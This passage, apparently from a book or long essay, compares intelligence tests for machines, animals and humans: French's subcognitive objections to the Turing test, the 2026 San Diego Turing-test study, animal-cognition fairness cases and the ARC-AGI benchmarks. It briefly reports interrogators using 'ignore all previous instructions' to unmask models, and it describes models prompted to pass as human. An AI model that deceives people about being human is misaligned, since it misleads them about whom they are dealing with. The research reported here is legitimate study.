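This history helps explain why a typed test seemed natural in England in 1950, but the link to Turing is weaker than Pothos and Widdows suggest. The "mechanical" labour of a Victorian government office was largely copying documents, so the report of 1854 distinguished between two kinds of work that were both done with a pen. Turing wanted to separate the mind from the skin and the voice, and typing was a convenient way to hide the body. That reason for using typing doesn't imply that people who write well are more intelligent than people who do manual work such as repairing boilers.

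### French's argument that typing doesn't hide the body

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, argues that Turing's line can't be drawn. He imagines an island where the only flying things anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, so they settle for a test. They watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and probably every bird except the local seagulls. French thinks the Turing test has the same fault.

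His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The interrogator may ask any question that people of the contestants' culture can answer.
2. The answers to many such questions depend on associations that people aren't conscious of having.
3. People acquire these associations by living for years with a human body in a human society.
4. Nobody could program them all in by hand, so a machine could get them only by living as people do.
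5. Given enough of these questions, an interrogator will therefore unmask any machine that hasn't lived that way.

French concludes that the test detects human intelligence, not intelligence in general. He accepts that whatever passes is intelligent, but objects that a machine, or a visitor from another planet, could be extremely intelligent and have no chance of passing.

French calls questions of the second kind "subcognitive". In one, the interrogator asks the contestants to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers would think it awful, perhaps because it reminds them of "ugh", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" would be a bad surname for a glamorous film star but a rather sweet name for a teddy bear, since it resembles "cuddly" and recalls the Ugly Duckling. No dictionary contains either word. Other questions combine ordinary words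 in odd ways, asking about pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows, or dry leaves as hiding places. A definition of dry leaves won't mention hiding, but anyone who crawled under a pile of them as a child knows they can hide a person.

Before the test, the interrogator asks ordinary people between fifty and a hundred such questions and averages their answers. The contestant whose answers are closer to those averages is almost certainly the human.

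French argues that even if these questions seem unfair, nobody could say which ones the rules should forbid. Seeing an analogy, or stretching a category to cover a new case, relies on the same network of associations, and an intelligence test without analogy would be left with factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Turing's own imaginary interrogator asks about the wording of a Shakespeare sonnet.

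The third premise involves the body. French imagines someone exactly like other people except that his eyes are on his knees. Long trousers, bicycles and crowded corridors would mean something quite different to him, and his typed answers would reveal this, although nobody thinks the position of the eyes is essential to intelligence.

*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) proposes questions that depend more directly on having a human body. French asks contestants to rate the smell of fried garlic, a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor. He also asks whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold soup, a slap on the backside, cold water on the head or a foot waking up after being asleep, and reports that everyone he has asked chose the foot. In another question, contestants press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and then try to part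 each remaining pair of fingertips. The ring fingers won't separate. A person finds this out in seconds, but a machine without hands would need detailed knowledge of the muscles to answer.

French admits that such questions would also eliminate many intelligent people, including those with disabilities and those from other cultures. He doesn't mind this when the aim is to catch computers, but he says it makes the test a poor measure of general intelligence.

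### Harnad's test with the screen removed

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thought that Turing's test required too little because it covered only what he calls "pen-pal" performance. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) starts from the problem of how anyone can know that another body has a mind. In practice, people judge by whether it can do everything that a body with a mind can do. Harnad argues that manipulating symbols is not enough for having a mind, however sensible the results look to a reader, and that a candidate must also have the abilities of a robot.

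French describes the series of tests that Harnad eventually set out. The lowest level consists of "toy" versions restricted to a few topics, and the next is Turing's typed test. The Total Turing Test, one level higher, also lets the interrogator see, hear and touch the contestants. Two further levels require the machine to match a person internally, the first in details such as wiring and the colour of blood, and the second down to the last electron. Harnad considers the Total Turing Test the right level because it alone requires the machine's symbols to connect with the things they stand for.

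French replies that the extra level is unnecessary, since typed questions already detect differences between bodies. But the two are partly discussing different questions, because Harnad wants to know when a machine has a mind. His test would measure intelligence less well than Turing's, because it adds all the bodily abilities that Turing deliberately left out. Madeleine, the blind patient whom Sacks described, could have conversed well but would have failed any test that required the full range of human movement.

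### Smells that a search engine can rate

The first serious attempt to answer French's questions without a body used a search engine. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, relied on the principle that related words tend to turn up near each other. To rate coconut shells as musical instruments, he counted the web pages that mention coconut shells, then counted how many of those have "musical instruments" within ten words. The figures were:

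| | Pages | With "musical instruments" nearby | Rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut shells | 1,880 | 5 | 10 |
| Radios | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 4 |
| Banana peels | 2,998 | 1 | 1 |

Turney rescaled the proportions into ratings, so that the highest became 10 and the lowest 1. When he informally asked people about the order, they agreed with it, and French had rated radios 3 or 4 in 1990. For the smells, Turney compared how often each phrase occurred near "nice" and near "bad". The ocean got 7, and freshly baked bread got 10. He fixed each calculation before running it and allowed himself one attempt per question, so that he couldn't adjust the method until the answers looked right.

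The evidence is thin, though. Turney answered eleven questions, and for five of them the search found one relevant page or none. The wet bath towel and the hospital corridor both scored 5 only because that was the default when the search found nothing. "Flugly" did badly as an actress's name because the only page with a similar word near "actress" contained "Fluid", from the name of a milk promotion board. Turney did establish that some of the associations French had in mind can be found in what people write. He agreed with French that the test is too human, and disagreed only about whether a machine needs a body to pass.

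Language models learn from far more text and in a much subtler way, but the traces still seem uneven. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from human volunteers. The models agreed with people most on properties that have little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. They agreed less on sensory properties and least on motor ones, such as how much a word involves the hands or feet. Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties. An interrogator who knew how people answer questions about feet on average might therefore have had a real advantage over those models.

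### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The interrogators in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) had no such preparation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants online. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human contestant. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

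The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA was there to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B, played under two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background such as recent news. The "persona" set also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human:

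| | Minimal instructions | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% (no instructions) | – |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Its successor GPT-5, with the persona, won 59% of its games, Llama again won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

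GPT-4.5's score of 73% shows a detectable difference between the model and people, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have found the human nearly three times in four. Two indistinguishable contestants would each score about 50%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and suggest that interrogators were comparing each contestant with their own idea of a human being, which a machine can fit better than a real person does. They also wonder whether the human contestants would have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

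The effect of the persona is open to more than one reading. Jones and Bergen say it doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a model that got none would simply admit to being AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models are able to appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. A Finnish experiment gives some reason to doubt the second half of this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions. In 36 games in Finnish, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with 3 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail, partly because it would have seen much less Finnish than English. (With so few games, the result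 is still compatible with judges having a moderate ability to spot the machine.)

### What the interrogators asked

Very few of these conversations resembled the examination French had in mind. In San Diego, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as typing errors. A lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that they were talking to a human.

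Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Typing nonsense or telling the contestant to ignore all previous instructions worked better, though few interrogators tried either. In the Finnish games, judges who relied on evidence of bodily or local experience were right as often as they were wrong, over 14 exchanges. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

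Segersven and Henttonen mention some evidence on the other side. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model had the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers may be better judges of talk about climbing than most people are of talk about the weather. It may also be that fewer people have written about being frightened on a rock face than about being in love.

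### Which premise fails

French's fourth premise offers a machine only two ways to get human associations, which are to have somebody program them in or to live a human life. Language models use a third, which is to learn from what people with bodies have written. The human body has shaped the interrogator's questions, but it has also shaped the training text, and a system that has absorbed enough of the text can often answer the questions without having a body. French later saw this possibility himself. In French, in *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, he repeats the puzzle about the fingers and asks what would follow if advances in collecting and analysing data led to a bodiless computer that could solve it. (That particular puzzle is no longer much use, because French's articles give the answer.)

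A model might still fail if French questioned it. The interrogators in San Diego didn't have a hundred ratings questions and a table of average human answers, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that questions about movement would be the best ones to ask. French's fifth premise may remain true of some models.

But his scoring method favours machines, because it identifies the human as whoever is closer to the average, and real people are not very close to it. Suppose individuals typically differ from the average rating by 2 points on each question. A machine whose answers are typically off by only 1 point would be closer than most people, and the interrogator would declare it the human. A machine trained on the writing of millions of people is well placed to give average answers. An interrogator could correct for this by suspecting contestants who are too typical, but would then have to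 know how much people normally vary and which oddities go together in one person.

French's conclusion about what the test measures doesn't need the fourth premise. A being that had neither lived among people nor read what they wrote would still fail, however intelligent it was. Sociologists have found something similar with human players. According to Segersven and Henttonen, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority in such a game, which nobody would take as a measure of their intelligence. They therefore treat the game as a test of whether a contestant can present itself as a member of a particular social world, and Jones and Bergen say it can be read as a test of humanlikeness.

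### Rejecting a test because a machine passed it

Pothos and Widdows conclude more broadly that chatbots expose a "fatal weakness" in intelligence tests based on language, because chatbots are superb with words and yet people are unsure whether they are intelligent. *AI and its consequences for the written word*, a 2024 article, gives a reason for this doubt. The Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér wrote that what is dimly said is dimly thought, and readers of ChatGPT are inclined to assume the reverse, that what is clearly said is clearly thought. The article points out that this inference is invalid, although its conclusion may be true.

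An obvious objection to Pothos and Widdows is that they are rejecting a test because a machine passed it. Examiners accepted good written answers as evidence of intelligence for centuries, and that evidence was dismissed only when something other than a person could produce it. Turing expected this resistance, especially from intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and like to base human superiority on it. Pothos and Widdows are aware of the objection and suggest instead that people revise their tests as they come to understand intelligence better. Either explanation could be true, and deciding between them depends on whether there was a reason to distrust the test regardless of who or what passed it.

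French's objection came decades before any machine passed, but it gives little support to people who doubt that passing shows intelligence. He thought the test would fail intelligent candidates, not that it would pass unintelligent ones. His 1990 position would commit him to calling a chatbot intelligent if it passed a rigorous version. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block give the doubters more support, since they objected in the early 1980s that a machine could pass by imitating the surface of conversation.

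The San Diego results also show that this test would be a bad measure of intelligence even if every contestant were human. Interrogators picked GPT-4o as the human no more often than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can pass examinations and ELIZA mostly turns the user's remarks into questions. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a paragraph about slang and shyness, although the paragraph almost certainly did not double its intelligence.

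Pothos and Widdows's other complaint, that ChatGPT drew an inaccurate chessboard in early 2025, is out of date. They noted even then that newer versions drew more accurate diagrams. A failure to draw is also weak evidence about what is wrong with tests that use only words.

The fatal weakness is in tests that treat sounding right as the evidence, and many written tests don't depend on that. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture with a written proof, and mathematicians could check each step without considering whether its author seemed human. The Northcote and Trevelyan examiners were in a weaker position because they had to treat a good essay as a sign of other abilities. As with chess, that is a safer guess about a person than about a machine.

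## Fair tests for different bodies

Psychologists usually can't tell animals what to do, so they test them by putting out food or some other object of interest and watching what the animals do. This means a test of an animal's mind is always partly a test of its body. As a result, psychologists have badly underrated some species and have had to work out ways to catch the mistake.

Doctors have made the same mistake with people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, which leaves a conscious person almost completely paralysed. Those around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

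### Performance and competence

Competence is what a test-taker can do when nothing irrelevant stands in its way, and performance is what it does on a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. Firestone (2020) explains in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that English speakers get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. If they can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, it is because they don't know the language.

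Auxiliary demands are whatever a test requires besides the ability it targets. If the question is what babies know about gravity, the muscular control needed to hold on to a toy is an auxiliary demand, so babies who drop their favourite toys may still know that things fall. When experimenters use a puppet show instead, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. Staring also has auxiliary demands, such as working eyes, but babies can meet them.

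A tester can therefore miss an ability because the test suits another kind of body, or credit one that isn't there because the test-taker can pass without it. Guarding against one error can make the other more likely, since a test that has become easier to take may no longer require the ability.

### Strings for gibbons

Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells a story from a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal about a test in which animals had to use a thin stick to bring a banana within reach. Chimpanzees and some monkeys did this quickly, but gibbons failed, and researchers considered them backward. Benjamin Beck realised that the gibbons' hands might be the reason. Gibbons swing through trees on long fingers that work like hooks, which makes it hard for them to pick up something thin from a flat surface.

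In 1967 Beck tested gibbons on a related problem, in which several strings run towards the animal and only one has food on the end. Earlier experimenters had laid the strings on the ground. Beck raised them to about shoulder height, where a gibbon could hook its fingers round them, and the gibbons solved the problems.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface should neither add information about the task nor hide any. Beck's change meets that standard, because the gibbon still had to see which string led to the food. A score with strings on the ground had measured one thing in chimpanzees and partly another in gibbons, which psychometricians would call a failure of measurement invariance. Later work supports Beck's diagnosis. Mootnick, Anderson and Cunningham (2006), in *Object manipulation to obtain a food reward in hoolock gibbons, Bunopithecus hoolock*, gave gibbons a rake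 with no specific training, and they pulled in food with it in under 90 seconds on their first try. (They only had to pull, which is easier than steering a loose stick.)

String tests can also make an animal look cleverer than it is. Many birds will pull up food that hangs from a string, and some researchers have attributed this to planning or insight. *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, about a New Zealand parrot, describes a simpler possibility. The bird may try various things and repeat whatever brings the food closer, without understanding that the string connects it to the food. Trial and error is harder when the bird has to choose between strings, because it must pick one before anything has moved.

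### A stick and a cube for elephants

During the First World War, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung bananas out of reach of chimpanzees, and some of them suddenly fetched boxes or sticks to get at the fruit. Elephants had done poorly on such problems. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington bamboo sticks and put fruit beyond the bars of their enclosure (*Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, 2011). None ever reached for the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and to try to pry doors open.

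The researchers then hung a baited branch from a cable in the yard and left sticks and something sturdy to stand on some distance away. Two females, aged 33 and 61, had an aluminium tub. Kandula, a 7-year-old male, had a plastic cube 61 centimetres high that he already knew as a toy. In 28 sessions, most of them about 20 minutes long, the females stretched towards the food but never moved the tub. Kandula did no better for six sessions. In the seventh, he left the food, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on the cube and pulled the branch down.

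The next day he used the cube like this nine times, and he also rolled it to the edge of the yard to reach some blossoms. Later he fetched it from a passage where he couldn't see it when he entered the yard. When the researchers replaced it with a tractor tyre, he used the tyre in three sessions out of four. When he had only smaller objects, he stood on a large ball and sometimes stacked two blocks, though the blocks left his trunk several inches short.

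Foerder and colleagues think earlier experimenters had wrongly treated the trunk as a hand. An elephant finds food by smelling and touching it with the tip of its trunk. Holding a stick curls the tip back and may close it, so the elephant loses track of the food when it needs to find it. Standing on a cube brings the trunk closer to the food and leaves the tip free.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because a familiar toy differs from a stick in other ways. Experimenters could test it by giving elephants a stick to press a distant lever that releases fruit somewhere else, so that they wouldn't need to smell anything while holding the stick. If they still ignored the stick, that would count against the explanation.

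We could also make the opposite error and read too much into Kandula's success. In *Insight in the Pigeon*, Epstein (1984) reports that pigeons solved one of Köhler's problems much as chimpanzees had. The pigeons had first learned, in separate lessons, to push a box towards a target and to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When the banana was out of reach and the box was elsewhere, they combined the two skills. Kandula, too, had been trained to stand on a tub and had pushed things around before. Foerder and colleagues answer that nobody had taught him the whole sequence, but the same was true of the pigeons. His success is good evidence that an elephant can combine old skills in a new way, but weaker evidence of insight, if insight means more than that.

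### A mirror made of scent

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put red dye on the foreheads of chimpanzees and showed them a mirror. The chimpanzees used the mirror to explore the mark, which dogs don't do. Gallup took this as evidence that the chimpanzees recognised themselves.

To pass the mirror test, an animal must not only recognise itself but also rely on sight, be able to reach the mark and care that it is there. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, scraped themselves after seeing a brown mark that looked like a parasite, but not after seeing marks in other colours. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, a 2025 paper, concludes that researchers should repeat the test on most species, using marks that mean something to them. Researchers have also simplified the test for animals that can't touch the mark, for instance by timing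 how long they look at it. *Through the looking glass* notes that many more kinds of animal appear to pass the simplified tests, which could mean either that the old test was unfair or that the new ones are too easy.

Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist at Barnard College, used smell instead of sight. *Smelling themselves* (Horowitz, 2017) describes how she gave 36 pet dogs 30 seconds at a time to investigate small tins. One tin might contain the dog's own urine and another the same urine with an added smell, which stood in for the mark on the forehead. She measured how long the dog sniffed at each.

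The added smell in Horowitz's first experiment came from diseased spleen tissue. Dogs spent longer on their own altered urine than on the unaltered sample, but they spent about as long on the tissue by itself, so they might just have been interested in the tissue. Horowitz therefore ran a second experiment with 12 dogs, using aniseed oil. This time the dogs sniffed the altered urine for longer than either their own plain urine or the aniseed alone.

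Gallup rejected the conclusion that dogs recognise themselves. In *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight*, he told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that a dog would notice a change to any familiar smell, such as its owner's. He and James Anderson also argued that a dog that knew the smell was its own should have gone on to sniff itself, the equivalent of touching the mark. Roberto Cazzolla Gatti, who had published a scent test a year before Horowitz, replies in *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* that his dogs did sometimes sniff themselves. But he tested only four dogs, they mostly sniffed one another, and he admits that the behaviour was hard to interpret.

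Gallup's objection about familiar smells seems right, and one of Horowitz's own results supports it. Thirteen dogs smelled their own urine alongside that of a dog they lived with, and spent about as long on each. One would expect this if they were sorting smells into familiar and unfamiliar rather than into self and other. Horowitz suggests adding the new smell to the housemate's urine as well. If that interested dogs as much as their own altered urine did, their interest would not depend on the urine being their own.

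Horowitz agrees that the two tests aren't exactly parallel, and points out that even people who recognise their own smell don't think of it as themselves. The scent test also has its own auxiliary demands. Dogs without practice at sniffing games did not reliably approach the tins, so Horowitz recruited only dogs whose owners encouraged sniffing.

Beck changed only the height of the strings, so his gibbons plausibly faced the same problem as the chimpanzees. Horowitz had to change the sense, the stimulus and the response, so her test is fairer to dogs but much less clearly measures the same ability. Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, proposes a profile for each species instead of a single verdict. The profile would include, for example, whether the species takes its own size into account when choosing a gap to squeeze through.

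### Macphail's challenge

In 1982 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that there was no good evidence of any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. A goldfish that fails where a monkey succeeds may not have seen the signal properly, may be bad at making the required movement, or may not have been hungry enough. Macphail called these contextual variables. He thought experimenters should assume the goldfish is as intelligent as the monkey unless they could rule out all such variables.

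Few psychologists accepted this, but it is hard to refute. There is always another auxiliary demand to blame for an animal's failure, and if any failure can be blamed on the test, nobody can show that an animal lacks an ability. No evidence could then disprove a claim of equal intelligence, which is a weakness in a scientific claim.

M. E. Bitterman had suggested a way to address this problem in the 1960s, which he called control by systematic variation. An experimenter can't make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common scale of hunger, but can test fish at many levels of hunger. If hunger explains the failure, the fish should succeed at some of those levels. The experimenter can also vary the signal and the response. Five levels of hunger, three kinds of signal and two ways of responding would give 30 conditions. Failure in all 30 wouldn't prove inability, but anyone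 who still blamed the test would have to name a demand that the experimenter hadn't varied, which could then be varied in a further experiment.

Bitterman's own work with the method overturned a claim about fish. When an experimenter keeps switching which of two options brings food, rats make fewer errors with each switch. Early experiments found no such improvement in fish, which looked like a difference in intelligence. But goldfish did improve under other training conditions.

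Kandula's mother, the 33-year-old elephant, is an example of why testers need to vary a test rather than just repeat it. Keepers had seen her move objects and stand on them to reach things several times in her adolescence, so she had once known how. But she never did it in the experiment, and more sessions with the same tub and fruit could not have revealed whether she had forgotten how or just didn't want the fruit enough.

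Some failures persist even when the test conditions change. Signing doesn't require a voice, so in the 1970s researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary was much smaller than that of a child with similar experience, and he learned none of the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The evidence comes from only one chimpanzee, but the limits of his voice can't explain his failure to learn the grammar of a signed language.

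### Image classifiers under human conditions

Firestone applies the same reasoning to neural networks that label pictures. These networks sometimes make bizarre mistakes, such as labeling a cat as a dog after a change to the picture too small for a person to see, or labeling a pattern of meaningless bars "crossword puzzle". Many researchers concluded from such mistakes that the networks process images very differently from people.

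But the network receives the image as a digital file, while a person sees it on a screen and through a fairly blurry eye. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. The altered picture of a cat looked doglike to people too, and those who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog.

Researchers can also test people under the machine's restrictions. The network could only output labels from a fixed list, so it could not give the answer "some bars on a swirly background". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, the participants agreed with the network's strange labels more often than chance.

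A fair test sometimes needs different materials for different test-takers, just as experimenters reward rats with water and children with stickers. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops suddenly when the patch shrinks below a certain size. In a study that used human viewers to select the patches, the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. When Christina Funke and colleagues used a network to select the patches, its accuracy dropped just as suddenly as people's.

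Networks still failed at one task, judging whether two simple shapes were the same or different. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to do this, and all of them stayed at or near chance. For one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The labels were the same for people and networks, sharper eyesight could not explain the human advantage, and ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. Firestone concluded that the difference was real, but only for networks of that design. That limit was wise, because in 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues got nearly perfect results on same-or-different problems from a newer kind of network that had already been trained on a huge number of captioned pictures.

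Such comparisons also depend on an accurate idea of what people can do. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "anthropofabulation" to score animals and machines against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed the mirror test, though people suppose that every human past infancy passes it. Nobody infers that the other 80 had no sense of self. They may have had little experience of mirrors, and the same explanation could apply to a dog that fails.

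### Language models and unfamiliar methods

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of anthropocentric bias. "Auxiliary oversight" means overlooking an irrelevant obstacle that makes a competent model fail. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means refusing to count a model's competence as genuine because it works differently from a human's.

A dispute about nested sentences, the kind Chomsky's distinction was made for, illustrates the first. Researchers had reported that language models, unlike people, did worse than chance on some of these sentences. In a 2024 paper, Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and a good deal of training, while the models had received neither. Given a short prompt with a few examples, large models did better than the people had. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested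 that people, too, might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as more were added. Solving the puzzle with *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models had to write out every move, which few people would manage without a mistake. Alex Lawsen replied that models could solve the 15-disc puzzle if they were allowed to write a short program that prints the moves.

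Neither version settles what the models could do. The collapse began at sizes where the full list would still have fitted into an answer, so length can't be the whole explanation. The program, on the other hand, is a standard textbook exercise, and a model could reproduce it from memory. Bitterman's approach would be to change the rules of the puzzle, so that the textbook program no longer works, and ask for a program again. (The software that connects a model to a test can also get in its way, which became a matter of dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.)

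Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question the assumption that language models should be tested on benchmarks designed for humans. They have a point when the aim is to find out what a model can do, just as researchers can study gibbons without using a test designed for chimpanzees.

Mechanistic chauvinism is harder to avoid, because a tester who accepts unfamiliar methods must still catch test-takers that pass by a trick. A small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023 suggests that new problems can help tell the two apart. The network had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It did this by turning the numbers into angles and combining them with trigonometry, which is not how a person would do it. But it had trained on only about 30% of the possible sums and got nearly all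 the others right, which it could not have done by memorising answers.

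## Puzzle tests without words and the effect of the interface

In 2019, Chollet published a test along with his definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It consists of wordless grid puzzles, each with its own rule, so solving one should help little with the next, and a good score should reflect learning rather than practised skill. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now calls this set ARC-AGI-1 and has added ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) and ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026). The series is the fullest attempt so far to test learning instead of skill.

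### One puzzle and four assumptions

In one of the public puzzles, the test-taker sees five pairs of grids. The first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second has the same lines, but yellow fills every area that they completely enclose. The test-taker then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce its partner, with every cell the right colour. Most people soon see that a shape with a gap stays black inside, without being told that enclosure matters.

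Even this puzzle requires some knowledge. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with the same knowledge, so he had to say what it was. He drew on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on core knowledge, the basic assumptions that she and others think human infants are born with. The puzzles rely on four kinds:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect one another by contact.
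- Some objects are agents, which pursue goals.
- Small collections have a number, so one can count them and compare them.
- Space has a geometry, with straight lines, symmetry, and an inside and an outside.

Chollet left out language because people have to learn it. He left out reflexes, such as a newborn's grip on a finger, because they are specific to the human body and would matter only to someone building an artificial human body. He also did not try to equalise inborn learning strategies, because he wants to measure them.

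ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper about it, the player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the aim. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers ban letters, numerals, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also keep the games' informal names secret, because a name might give away the aim.

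### Whether core knowledge is human

Other animals share the assumptions about objects, number and space. Newly hatched chicks, which have had very little time to learn, will look for a hidden object behind a screen large enough to conceal it. Disoriented rats use the shape of a room to work out which corner they want, and many animals can tell small numbers apart. Psychologists still argue about how much of this is inborn in human babies.

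An assumption can be common among animals without being general. Chicks, rats and people all live among solid things that stay where they are and can't be in two places at once. Computer files can be copied exactly, sit in ten folders and vanish without going anywhere, so a program that had only ever dealt with files would have to discover that objects persist. Chollet doesn't claim that the assumptions he lists are general. He lists them so that a tester can give them to a machine.

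A thought experiment shows how much the puzzles rely on built-in assumptions about space. Suppose the cells in the puzzle with the green lines were shuffled in the same way for every grid. The shuffled version would contain the same information and its rule would be just as regular, but hardly anyone would find it, because the loops would have become scattered dots. A learner with no built-in sense of space would find both versions equally hard. The puzzles therefore compare learners who already assume that neighbouring cells belong together. They are much less specific to humans than Binet's test with chocolate, but they are not neutral between all possible minds.

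ARC-AGI-3 also includes some human culture. One public game, ls20, gives the player three lives, a convention of video games. Someone who had never played a video game might not understand why the screen had gone back to the start, and would be in a similar position to the army recruits who had never held a pencil. It is unclear whether this favours people or language models, since the models have been trained on a lot of text about video games.

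### Grids as pictures and grids as numbers

A person doing these puzzles sees coloured squares, while a language model usually receives rows of numbers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* claims that people and AI systems received identical information about the games. Even if that is true, the two formats make different demands. People see a vertical green bar without effort. In text that lists the grid row by row, the same bar is a series of 3s separated by other numbers.

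Yudong Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 when it received them as text. It had more trouble when the text split an object across several rows. When the researchers gave it a list of the objects instead of the raw grid, it solved nearly twice as many. The list supplied only what people get automatically by looking at the grid, although one could still call it a hint.

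In the same year, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tried showing the model pictures instead, using very simple puzzles from ConceptARC, a collection built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". GPT-4 solved about two-thirds of the puzzles as text, but the version that could handle images solved only about a quarter from pictures. People solved nearly all of them. Pictures suit people best, but the model did worse with them, much as chimpanzees did well with strings on the ground and gibbons failed.

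Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and also asked them to state the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 produced about three-quarters of the grids correctly when it received the puzzles as text, roughly as many as people did. It produced fewer than a third correctly when it received pictures instead, even when it could run programs to analyse them.

With text, the rules the models stated often relied on superficial features and missed the intended idea, much more often than people's rules did. For example, if the idea is "keep the shape on top", the rule "keep the biggest shape" may happen to give the right grid. With pictures, the models quite often stated the right rule but coloured the wrong cells. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction with text and understated it with pictures. Putting a rule into words is also an auxiliary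 demand, but people had to meet it too.

### Practice for puzzles that nobody has seen

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of operations that a person had written. By 2024 the best entry, which trained further on each puzzle's examples, reached 53.5%. That December, o3 reached 87.5% on a different hidden set.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 300 seconds for one of these puzzles, compared with 30 for the originals. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. In December of that year, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, lists a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

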